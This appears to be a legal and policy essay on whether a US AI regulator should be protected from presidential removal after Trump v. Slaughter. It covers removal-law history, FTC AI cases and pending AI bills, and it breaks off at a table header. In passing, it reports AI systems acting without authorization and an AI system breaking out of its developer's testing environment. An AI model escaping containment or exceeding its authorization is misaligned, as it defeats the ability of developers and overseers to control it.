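# Should a US AI regulator be independent of the president?

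## What removal protection is, and what the Supreme Court decided

The United States has no federal agency whose main job is to regulate artificial intelligence. People who want one disagree about who should control it. Some favor a commission whose members serve fixed terms and whom the president could not fire over a policy disagreement. Others would put the regulator in an executive department such as Commerce or Energy, under a secretary whom the president can fire at will.

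Congress can still create an AI commission with several members and fixed terms. But it almost certainly cannot protect those members from dismissal if they regulate companies, because of the Supreme Court's June 29, 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, also concludes that Congress likely can no longer give such protection to commissioners who wield executive power.

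### The terms, and the FTC's design

Removal protection, or for-cause protection, is a law that lets the president fire an official only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. Without such a law, the president has at-will removal, the power to fire the official for any reason or none. An independent agency is a federal agency, usually with several members on fixed terms, whose leaders had removal protection by law or custom. The statutes for a few of these agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, contain no removal clause, but presidents long treated their members as protected anyway. Much of the legal fight is over what counts as executive power, the power that Article II of the Constitution gives the president.

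Congress modeled many independent agencies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency that has brought many of the federal cases about AI products. It dates from 1914 and has five seats. The president nominates the commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By statute, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

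Staggered terms meant that a new president inherited commissioners picked by earlier presidents, and the party limit kept the president's party out of two of the five seats. Both features depend on removal protection because, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent in Slaughter, a president who can fire commissioners at will can empty the other party's seats and cut any term short. Even with protection, the FTC was never fully independent of the White House. The president names its chair and can pressure it through the budget, and its priorities clearly shifted from one administration to the next.

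### From Myers to Slaughter

Apart from impeachment, the Constitution has no clause on how officers lose their jobs. The law on removal has grown out of practice and court decisions.

Myers v. United States (1926) arose after President Wilson fired a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that the president must be able to remove those who execute the laws for him. Taft's language was much broader than the law in dispute, which gave the Senate a veto over firings. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether Myers also applies to laws that only require the president to have cause for a firing.

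Nine years later the Court considered such a law. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner appointed by President Hoover, without giving cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the justices ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the FTC did "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work and held no executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies modeled on the FTC.

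Morrison v. Olson (1988) upheld removal protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated high officials. The Court dropped the "quasi" categories and asked whether the restriction kept the president from doing his constitutional job. In a footnote, it conceded that even the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. The Court left Humphrey's Executor in force but kept little of its reasoning.

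In Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2020), the Court announced a general rule that the president can remove executive officers at will, and it struck down the removal protection of the bureau's single director. It recognized two exceptions, one for expert commissions like the FTC and one for inferior officers, who work under a supervisor below the president. Three justices in the majority suggested that Congress could fix the defect by turning the bureau into a multimember agency, but in 2026 all three voted to rule out that fix.

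In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, leaving two Republicans. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and he alleged no neglect or malfeasance. He dismissed dozens of officials from independent commissions in this period, according to the Congressional Research Service, and members of at least eight agencies sued. Slaughter won in the district court because Humphrey's Executor concerned the same statute that protected her, and an appeals panel refused to suspend the ruling. The Supreme Court suspended it, took the case, and on June 29, 2026 ruled 6-3 for the president. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion overruled Humphrey's Executor. Justice Neil Gorsuch joined it and wrote separately about how much lawmaking power the president now gains.

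### The majority's argument and the dissent's objections

Roberts started from the text of Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in one person, the president. He reasoned that nobody can carry out all the laws alone, so the president works through officers, who exercise his power. If they could use it against his wishes, giving it to one person would mean little, so the president must be able to fire them at will. Roberts tied this to elections, since voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge.

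Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that there is one president but denied that this gives the president unlimited power to remove officers. Alexander Hamilton argued for a single executive in Federalist No. 70, and he evidently saw no contradiction in writing in No. 77 that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint." She added that the president does not even appoint officers alone, since Congress must first create the office and the Senate must confirm the nominee. She considered accountability one constitutional value among several, including continuity in government and impartial administration, and would have let Congress and the president balance them. Roberts answered that scholars still dispute whether Hamilton's "displace" meant "remove" or "replace," and that by 1793 Hamilton was listing removal among the executive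 powers.

The majority's main historical evidence is a debate in the First Congress. In 1789 the House considered a bill to create a Department of Foreign Affairs, whose secretary would be "removable by the President." James Madison's allies persuaded the House to delete those words because they might have implied that Congress was granting the president this power. The House replaced them with a clause about who would keep the department's papers whenever the president removed the secretary. Lawyers call this the Decision of 1789. The majority took it as confirmation that the Constitution gives the president the removal power, and that Congress can no more restrict it than it can restrict the pardon power. Sotomayor replied that the House was debating whether the Senate had to agree to a firing. No version of the bill would have barred Congress from limiting the causes for removal.

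Both sides also relied on later practice. Sotomayor pointed to the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt. Its five members included the chief justice and the vice president, neither of whom the president could fire from his main post. She argued more broadly that Congress had written for-cause clauses for commissions since 1887, and that more than a dozen presidents had signed them. Roberts thought the president could have removed the two men from the commission while leaving them in their main posts. He gave the modern statutes little weight, citing INS v. Chadha (1983), in which the Court struck down a device that Congress had put into nearly 300 provisions over 50 years. But in Chadha the Court could rely on the Constitution's explicit rules for how a bill becomes law. The Constitution has no such explicit rules on removal, and Sotomayor was right to stress that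 difference.

The majority had the easier case on what the FTC does. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues in federal court. The Court had already classed each of these powers as executive, and Slaughter's lawyers did not argue otherwise. Sotomayor answered that the FTC of 1935 could also investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions, so nothing important had changed since the Court approved its design. This supports her argument from precedent, but it does little to defend the reasoning of Humphrey's Executor, which depended on the FTC having no executive power at all.

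The last dispute was over whether to keep a 91-year-old precedent even if it was wrong. Roberts listed five competing readings of which agencies it protected and concluded that nobody knew how to apply it. He also denied that Congress had a legitimate interest in relying on it, because an agency with more independence from the president tends to come under Congress's influence instead. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenters, to support this point. Sotomayor countered that the Court had needed to revisit protection for multimember commissions only once, in 1958, and blamed the recent confusion on the Court's own emergency orders. She wrote that Congress had given these agencies great power on the understanding that the president would not fully control them.

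### Scholars on the founding-era evidence

Law professors had argued over this history for years, and both opinions draw on their work. The majority draws much of its support from Aditya Bamzai and Saikrishna Prakash. In *The Executive Power of Removal* (2023), they concluded that the statutes of 1789 implicitly endorsed the view that the Constitution empowers the president to remove executive officers.

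Jed Shugerman reads the same record differently. In *The Indecisions of 1789* (2023), he traced how Madison's side first defended the phrase "removable by the President" as an explanation of the Constitution, then reversed course days later and settled for vaguer wording. In a later article, he collected examples of English officeholders, including some department heads, whom the Crown could not remove. These examples matter because the majority treats at-will removal as part of what "executive power" meant in the 1780s. Jane Manners and Lev Menand argued in 2021 that people of the founding era understood a fixed term of years, on its own, to rule out removal before the term ended. An 1820 law fits their view. It gave some officials four-year terms "but" made them removable at pleasure, which would have been unnecessary if officials with fixed terms could already be removed at will.

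The camps stand closer together than the two opinions do. Prakash himself concluded in 2006 that the lawmakers of 1789 had not ruled out limits by Congress on the president's removal power, and he and Bamzai accept that Parliament could override the English default of service at pleasure. Sotomayor's dissent in the Supreme Court quotes both concessions. The best evidence on the other side is Madison's own statement in the debate that the legislature had no right to "diminish or modify" the power. Yet Madison also said, of the comptroller of the Treasury, that there might be strong reasons for such an officer not to serve at the president's pleasure. (Roberts noted that the plan Madison then offered still let the president remove the comptroller.)

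This record is good evidence that the president may fire officers without the Senate's consent. The further claim that Congress may not even require a cause for firing them rests more on an inference from constitutional structure than on anything the First Congress voted for. Lower courts must apply the ruling whatever historians conclude, and how it applies to an AI regulator depends on what the agency does.

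### A hypothetical AI commission

Suppose Congress created an AI commission with five members, staggered terms, a limit on members from the same party, and a removal clause copied from the FTC's statute. The commission would license the most capable models before release, write safety rules, impose penalties after its own hearings, sue developers in federal court, and investigate accidents and publish its findings. Under the test in Slaughter, an agency that "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties exercises executive power.

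Three of the commission's powers match ones that the Supreme Court examined at the FTC:

- **Rules.** The FTC gives content to vague statutory terms such as "unfair or deceptive" practices. A commission that decided what counts as an unreasonable risk from an AI model would be doing the same work, and the Court calls that work executive.
- **Penalties.** FTC orders can bind a company, on pain of a fine, before any court sees the case. The Court treats in-house decisions of this kind as executive too.
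- **Lawsuits.** In Buckley v. Valeo (1976) the Court placed the discretion to sue for breaches of federal law with the president, and in Slaughter it put that discretion at the core of executive authority.

The FTC powers that Roberts discussed do not include licensing, but the general test almost certainly covers it. A commission that refuses a license stops a company from releasing its product, which is a very direct way to execute a mandate against a private party. Sotomayor listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates nuclear power, among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

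An AI accident board that studied failures and reported on them might keep removal protection. In Buckley the Court distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which Congress may treat as an aid to its own lawmaking. Roberts repeated the distinction and added that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its functions. But he also mentioned the FTC's inquiries into whether companies comply with the law alongside its enforcement, so an inquiry that can end in an order probably counts as enforcement. And Sotomayor thought the ruling could reach even the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters. A board that could fine a developer for withholding test results would be less likely to keep its protection than one that relied on cooperation.

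What remains of Humphrey's Executor covers only agencies with no executive power. A commission that licensed models would therefore lose protection for all its work, including publishing accident reports. To protect the investigators, Congress would have to put them in a separate agency.

If Congress passed the removal clause anyway, the courts would probably strike it down and leave the rest of the commission in place. The Supreme Court did this with other agencies in earlier cases, and Roberts described the practice with approval, though he did not decide the point for the FTC. The AI commission would then keep its licenses, rules and penalties, but the president could fire all five members.

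### What the Court left open

Roberts left several questions open in a passage that five justices joined and Justice Clarence Thomas did not. The most prominent concerned the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and the Court took it up the same day. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a member of the bank's Board of Governors, over an allegation that she made false statements on mortgage agreements. A district court order kept her in office while she sued. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused, 5-4, to lift that order.

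According to the official syllabus of the Cook decision, the Supreme Court denied the government's request on the narrow ground that the president gave Cook too little notice and no chance to respond. It also found the governors' removal protection constitutional, because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept out of the president's control. Published summaries disagree about how much the decision settled, and neither of the two cited here matches the syllabus exactly. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a ruling about procedure. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), reports a holding that the Federal Reserve belongs to a class of bodies without executive power, but the syllabus contains no such finding.

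The constitutional reasoning in Cook is thin. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the government had not contested the protection, and the majority addressed its constitutionality in reply to a dissent by Thomas. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the question was outside the case and deserved more than a few paragraphs, and that the majority's answer was in "serious tension" with Slaughter. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* finds the Court's account of the early banks superficial.

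An AI commission would be very unlikely to qualify for this exception. The Congressional Research Service infers from the two rulings that the Court may require other agencies to show a founding-era counterpart, and nothing in the 1790s resembled a licensing body for a new technology. The majority gave no sign of extending the exception beyond monetary policy, though Sotomayor asked why the principle behind it should stop there, and an advocate for an AI commission would ask the same. DLA Piper's reading would not help the commission either, because a body that licenses and fines companies clearly has executive power.

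The Court also left "non-Article III courts" out of its ruling. These are tribunals, such as the Tax Court, that Congress has created outside the regular judiciary. Defenders of a separate tribunal that only heard developers' appeals against penalties could argue that it is one of these courts. Whether that argument would succeed is uncertain, because the Court has said that agencies inside the executive branch exercise executive power when they decide cases, and Roberts did not explain why the Tax Court might differ.

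Inferior officers matter more for the AI proposals that rely on an existing department. Congress could let the secretary of commerce appoint the director of an AI office and forbid the director's removal without cause. Two precedents support such a law. In United States v. Perkins (1886) the Court allowed limits on the removal of inferior officers appointed by a department head, and in Morrison it upheld them for the independent counsel. The majority in Slaughter overruled neither precedent, but its reasoning threatens both. Roberts quoted Madison on a chain of dependence that runs down to "the lowest officers," and the government did not deny at oral argument that its logic extended that far. In *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), Jones Day expects litigants to use this reasoning against civil service protections as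 well.

Even the older law might not cover the director of an AI office. Before Slaughter, the Court had described the exception as one for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority, and a director who licenses models and writes rules has substantial policymaking and administrative authority. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service said it was unresolved whether Congress may still restrict the removal of such inferior officers, and whether the president may personally fire an official whom a department head appointed.

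## The argument for an independent AI commission

### Proposals from 2014 to 2023

Most people who proposed a federal AI agency before 2026 wrote much more about its powers than about who could fire its leaders. Ryan Calo, a law professor, made one of the earliest proposals in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). His commission would have advised other agencies, lawmakers and courts on robots and AI, and at first it would have written no rules. He wanted it because the government's expertise was scattered across agencies that each dealt with one kind of machine. The leaders of a purely advisory body might well keep their legal protection against being fired by the president even after Trump v. Slaughter, but a president would have little reason to interfere with such a body.

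Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, went further in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). His agency would certify AI systems as safe. Developers could still sell uncertified systems, but they would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. Makers of certified systems would pay only for negligence. Scherer wanted specialists in an independent agency to judge each system's safety, so that electoral politics would not decide it. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) called for an agency that would sort algorithms by risk, set standards, and approve the most dangerous ones before sale. Tutt's model, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is not independent. As the technology policy scholar MacCarthy points out in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided* (2026), the FDA belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, and the president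 can dismiss its head at will. MacCarthy argues that custom, rather than any legal barrier, keeps politicians out of the FDA's scientific decisions.

Interest grew after the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. His plan did not specify who should control the agency. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for an "independent oversight body" that would license and audit developers of advanced models. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, which would protect the body from the industry but not from the president. The two senators later wrote a bill that gave a testing program to the Department of Energy.

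Two bills from 2023 would have created commissions. Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch, both Democrats, proposed a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission that could write rules for online platforms, investigate them and fine them. Their bill expanded an earlier version to cover companies that offer AI-generated content. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed a bipartisan commission that would license the largest technology companies and could revoke a license for repeated, serious lawbreaking. Neither bill was mainly about AI, and neither became law.

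In 2023, after Seila Law, a commission was also the only kind of regulator whose top officials Congress could still protect from being fired at will by the president. The June 2026 ruling ended that option. In a post quoted in Axios' *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC*, Ben Rossen, a former FTC lawyer who works at OpenAI, wrote that the ruling made a federal body that could independently assess frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models) and impose binding consequences "a lot harder, if not impossible."

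### What protection was meant to achieve

The argument for protected commissioners rests on three claims:

- A president who controls the regulator will press it to favor some companies and punish others.
- Removal protection weakens that pressure.
- Members from the other party, if the president cannot fire them, improve the commission's decisions and expose bad ones.

AI licensing would give a president unusually good opportunities for favoritism. There are few frontier developers, and one could lose its lead if its license were delayed by a few months. A standard such as "unreasonable risk" is also vague enough that a favor could be presented as a technical judgment.

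Rebecca Slaughter (2026) credited removal protection with four benefits in *Keynote Remarks*, a speech she gave to an antitrust conference five weeks after losing her case. She said it guarded against corruption, made the majority engage with opposing views, let the public see disagreements, and rewarded consensus, which made decisions last longer. She asked her audience to look for other ways to get the same results, since the Court had ruled out the protection but not the goals it served.

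Democrats have made the point about corruption more bluntly. Alvaro Bedoya, the other commissioner Trump fired, said in March 2025 that the president wanted the FTC to be "a lapdog for his golfing buddies." After the ruling, Slaughter told reporters that Congress had intended commissioners to serve as watchdogs, "not as lapdogs of the president," according to Axios. Senate Democrats led by Amy Klobuchar asked Trump to reverse the firings and stressed Congress's authority to create bipartisan commissions.

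Some Republicans shared this view. William Kovacic, a Republican who chaired the FTC under George W. Bush, defended the protection in *A Defense of the 'For Cause' Termination Provisions* (Gavil and Kovacic 2025), written with Andrew Gavil, a law professor and former FTC official. They argued that "independent" was always a misleading word for the FTC. In their view, the protection took little power from presidents, who already had strong influence over the agency, and gave the FTC much of its credibility.

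### Pressure from the White House and from Congress

Slaughter's best example of resistance to presidential pressure is Joseph Simons, the Republican who chaired the FTC in Trump's first term. According to press reports, Trump pressed him to use the agency against political speech. Simons refused and kept his job. Since the firings, she said, the FTC has sent Apple and Google warning letters that similarly seemed to punish speech, and it has gone after Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. A court found that the agency had violated the First Amendment in its actions against Media Matters.

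This is good evidence that presidents apply such pressure, but weaker evidence that the removal clause stopped it, because Slaughter also noted that Trump was facing reelection at the time, and a public fight with his own appointee might have hurt him. In the Media Matters case, a court stopped the FTC without help from a protected commissioner. An AI developer could also sue, but it would often have a weaker case. The First Amendment gives a media group a strong defense, whereas a developer whose license is delayed would have to prove that the commission's safety concerns were a pretext.

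Slaughter also compared two FTC settlements. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over its handling of user data, and the two Democratic commissioners published dissents because they thought the terms too weak to deter the company. In 2025 Amazon agreed, just before trial, to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had trapped customers in Prime subscriptions. By then Trump had fired the Democratic commissioners, and Amazon had donated to his inauguration and paid the first lady $40 million for the rights to a documentary. Slaughter said she did not know whether Amazon had bought a lenient deal, because neither she nor anyone else with a reason to object had seen the evidence in the FTC's files.

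Elena Kagan argued in her 2001 article *Presidential Administration* that independence from the president makes an agency more dependent on Congress, a point Chief Justice Roberts quoted against her side. The FTC's history supports her view, which is a problem for this whole line of argument. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising to children. In 1980 Congress briefly let the agency's funding lapse and passed a law that blocked the rule. The commissioners' protection from removal did not prevent this. The members of Congress who controlled an AI commission's budget could press it in the same way, and AI companies would lobby them to do so.

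Defenders of the commission model can partly answer this objection. Congress funds executive departments too, so a regulator inside Commerce would face pressure from both committees and the president. However, a president may shield his own department from a hostile committee, and has less reason to shield a commission he does not control. Congress also needs votes from many members to cut a budget or change a law, and it usually acts in public, which makes a quiet favor to one company harder to arrange. Kagan accepted in the article that Congress had broad power to insulate agencies from the president. She identified a real drawback of independence, but it does not cancel the benefit of keeping one person from deciding which developer gets a license.

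### Agendas and individual decisions

MacCarthy doubts that the protection did much. He argues that the president can name any member of a commission as chair, and that the chair sets its priorities. He cites the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms. Its chair under President Obama imposed net neutrality, rules on how internet providers treat traffic, and its chair in Trump's first term repealed them. MacCarthy regards such swings as part of democracy and expects the June ruling to give presidents only a little more power.

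He is right about agendas. Even Gavil and Kovacic, who defend the protection, concede that commissioners other than the chair have virtually no executive power on their own. But the protection did matter in individual cases, which a commission decides by majority vote. The chair of the previous section's hypothetical five-member AI commission could tell the staff to start with tests for help with biological weapons, but would need three votes to refuse a company a license. Under the old law, if the president wanted the refusal and two members of his own party disagreed, he could have demoted a chair, but the demoted chair would have kept a seat and a vote. Now he can fire both members, or let them know that he might.

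MacCarthy grants this point. He writes that a president can now remove any commissioner inclined to vote the "wrong" way, limited mainly by the practical need to keep a quorum, the minimum number of members a commission needs to act. He would still give a new digital regulator several members from both parties. His objection therefore leaves a narrower argument, that protection from removal matters for decisions about particular companies but hardly at all for general policy. This is still important for AI because a licensing commission would mostly make decisions about particular companies.

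### Minority members and the norms they relied on

Maureen Ohlhausen, a Republican and former acting chair of the FTC, spoke at the same conference as Slaughter. According to the American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteur's Report* (2026), she largely agreed that the four benefits were real but thought they came more from the FTC's norms than from the law, and she said some of those norms had started to break down under President Biden. Bilal Sayyed, another former FTC official, added that many executive agencies work well even though the president can fire their leaders.

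Slaughter's own speech contains some of the best evidence for Ohlhausen's view. FTC staff used to give all five commissioners the same information, but no statute required it, and minority members of the FCC never felt they had equal access. When a court order briefly returned Slaughter to office in September 2025, she learned that a new rule barred staff from speaking directly with any commissioner except the chair, so she regained her legal protection without the access that had made it useful. Chairs also resigned by custom when the other party won the White House. Slaughter admitted that, as a Senate aide, she once tried to persuade a Democratic chair at another commission to stay and hold the majority against Trump. The chair refused because "that was not done," although the law would have allowed it.

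The law also cannot fill an empty seat. The FTC's two Republicans left voluntarily during the Biden administration, leaving only Democratic members for a time. Slaughter recalled wondering then what her former colleagues would have said.

Still, several of the norms depended on a minority that the president could not dismiss at will. Chairs bargained with members of the other party because those members were present and could embarrass them. To win votes from Slaughter and her fellow Democrat Rohit Chopra, Simons let staff pursue individual executives. When the FTC ruled against a merger between the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, its Democratic chair, Lina Khan, worked to win the support of Christine Wilson, a Republican. The appeals court later adopted much of Wilson's reasoning. Near the end of the Biden administration, the Democratic majority gave up provisions it wanted in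 a new merger form so that Republicans would support the form and it might survive under the next president.

Andrew Ferguson, the Republican who now chairs the FTC, made a similar point in an interview a week before Trump fired the Democrats, saying he had written more than 400 pages of dissents as a minority member and "I think that that adds value." Slaughter believed that the first public split between Ferguson and his remaining colleague, Mark Meador, came in late July 2026, and their statements about it were brief. Ohlhausen's objection shows that protection from removal was never enough to guarantee the benefits Slaughter described, but without it the president can fire minority members at will.

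### The FTC's AI cases before and after the firings

The FTC worked on AI both before and after Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, but comparing its AI cases from the two periods gives only weak evidence about independence, because control of the White House changed at almost the same time. Trump had made Ferguson chair in January, and a new Republican majority would have changed the agency's priorities even if both Democrats had stayed, as new majorities did under the old law. The Biden years show little about whether the agency would resist a president, because his own appointees ran it and mostly shared his aims.

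The main cases from those years do not clearly support the argument. In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. All three commissioners who voted were Democrats, so the case provides no evidence about the value of having minority-party commissioners. In September 2024 the agency acted against five companies in a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. Most of these cases concerned false claims about AI products, such as a "robot lawyer" that could not do a lawyer's work, and the two Republicans who had joined the commission by then supported those cases.

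They dissented in the case of Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce product reviews. The majority thought the tool gave users the means to post fake reviews. Ferguson objected that the FTC was condemning a tool merely because someone might misuse it. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair and no Democrats left, the agency reopened the order against Rytr and set it aside. It cited the administration's AI Action Plan, which had called for a review of old FTC orders that burdened AI. Ferguson had published the same view when Biden was president, so the reversal is not clear evidence of obedience to the White House. But the firings had removed anyone likely to dissent in defense of the original order.

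The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots also does not fit a simple story of favoritism. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, to explain how they tested for and limited risks to children and teenagers. The earlier commission could easily have opened the same inquiry, but the presentation was more partisan. In the FTC's announcement, Ferguson called child safety online "a top priority for the Trump-Vance FTC."

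Presidential direction is clearest in the AI policy statement the FTC proposed on July 1, 2026, two days after the Supreme Court's ruling. In the draft, the FTC (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it distorts its AI system's answers for undisclosed ideological ends. It adds that federal law can override state laws that require such changes, and names Colorado's AI law as an example. *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a post on the law blog Inside Privacy, notes that most of the agency's earlier AI work dealt with false claims about what products could do. Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025, whereas Biden's 2021 order on competition had only "encouraged" the FTC's chair to act. Ferguson said the final version would advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI.

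In *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, Branch (2026) sees the draft as an early sign of how the ruling will draw the agency toward the White House, although he allows that it may reflect only this administration. The timing does not support a direct link to the ruling, since Trump gave the order six months before the Court decided the case. Ferguson's FTC also missed the order's 90-day deadline by almost four months, according to the dates in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty 2026). The firings may have mattered more than the ruling. If the old protection from removal had kept Slaughter and Bedoya in their seats, they might have blocked the draft as well as dissented. The vote to publish it was 2-0, so two no votes would have defeated it on a tie unless Trump had first filled the vacant Republican seat.

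The draft is also an example of how a regulator can pressure companies without bringing a case. The digital rights group EFF (2026) and two allied organizations told the FTC that vague standards for accuracy would invite "jawboning," meaning informal pressure on developers to change their models' answers. A developer that wants to avoid an investigation has to guess which answers the commissioners will consider ideological, and the commissioners now depend on the president for their jobs.

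On September 30, 2026, the FTC announced a probe of AI labs, one day after technology leaders signed a pledge of self-regulation at the White House (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in the probe, which CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes as a consumer protection investigation begun that summer. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the day the company began pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic, already the target of other government orders that year, had warned in its share filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate scrutiny. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, writes that the administration's focus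 on the company "appears to confirm" the warning.

That inference goes further than the evidence. OpenAI received a subpoena too, and an FTC spokesperson told Curi that unnamed people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify. Reports of AI systems acting without authorization had given any consumer protection agency a reason to ask questions. In January 2024, when its commissioners were still protected from at-will removal, the FTC had also ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and three larger firms to hand over information about their investments and partnerships.

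Two Democratic commissioners protected from removal might not have stopped the 2026 demands, because a single commissioner can sign such a demand once the FTC has authorized an investigation. They would have had more influence when the commissioners vote on a complaint or settlement. A minority member who had read the file could then have told the public whether the evidence justified the agency's treatment of Anthropic.

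## The argument for presidential control

Most people who want the president to control an AI regulator argue, as Chief Justice Roberts did in *Slaughter*, that voters can punish bad regulation only if the president they elect controls the regulator. Two other arguments apply especially to AI. The first is that frontier AI is partly a security matter, and the officials who handle it need classified information and may have only days to decide. The second is that a single chain of command keeps policy consistent, whereas an independent commission could license a model that the Pentagon considers dangerous.

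Some Democrats accept the accountability premise too. Elena Kagan, who had worked in the Clinton White House, argued in *Presidential Administration* that the public can see more easily who is responsible for regulation when the president openly directs it. Her argument depends on openness, because a president who directs an agency in private gains power over it while avoiding the blame. The premise is usually overstated, though. Voters also elect Congress, they cannot judge a president on AI alone, and a second-term president will not face them again.

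### The administration's position

Trump signed an executive order on independent agencies, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, on February 18, 2025, a month before he fired the FTC's Democrats. He wrote that officials with vast executive power must be "supervised and controlled by the people's elected President," and that lax supervision had prevented "a unified and coherent execution of Federal law."

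Trump's order required independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House office that already reviewed rules from executive departments. It had the budget director set performance standards for the agencies' leaders and review the agencies' spending. It also bound agency staff to the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

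Under this order, an AI commission would have to submit a draft definition of "unreasonable risk" to the White House for review before publishing it. The review covers rules, not individual licensing decisions, so a president who wanted to control one of those decisions would still depend on the power to fire commissioners.

The administration has mostly opposed a new AI regulator, and neither the order nor the Supreme Court's ruling requires anyone to favor one. In a December 2025 order aimed at state AI laws, Trump wrote that AI companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation." In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing agencies and industry standards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September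 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

The accord he was promoting is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A White House task force is now following up on the accord and has given the companies until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The six companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

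People can oppose a new regulator without supporting presidential control, and vice versa. MacCarthy wants a new digital regulator even though the president could fire its members. Senator Bernie Sanders's September 2026 bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The president could fire the department's secretary as easily as any other Cabinet member.

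A president who dislikes regulation and controls the regulator can leave its powers unused without asking Congress to repeal anything. Advocates of strict AI rules therefore have to worry about neglect as well as favoritism. The argument that presidential control makes the regulator accountable to voters does little to reassure them, because voters are more likely to notice a bad rule than the absence of a needed one.

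Some Republicans in Congress now want more than voluntary commitments. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in the wider debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Before then, administration officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced the FRONTIER Act to regulate frontier developers, saying it would give them "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana backed the bill after an AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment. In a statement published by Obernolte's office, she said such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors."

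Republicans and their allies disagree more openly about state law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal AI statute must override state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called overriding state law a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A president's power to fire federal officials has no bearing on this dispute, because it can align federal departments such as Commerce and the Pentagon but not the states.

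### Bills that put the regulator in a department

Members of both parties have mostly stopped proposing commissions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading proposals of December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

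When a statute has no removal clause, whoever appoints the responsible official can usually fire them without a Senate vote. The table applies this default rule to five proposals.

| Proposal | Official with the main powers | Who appoints | Who can fire |
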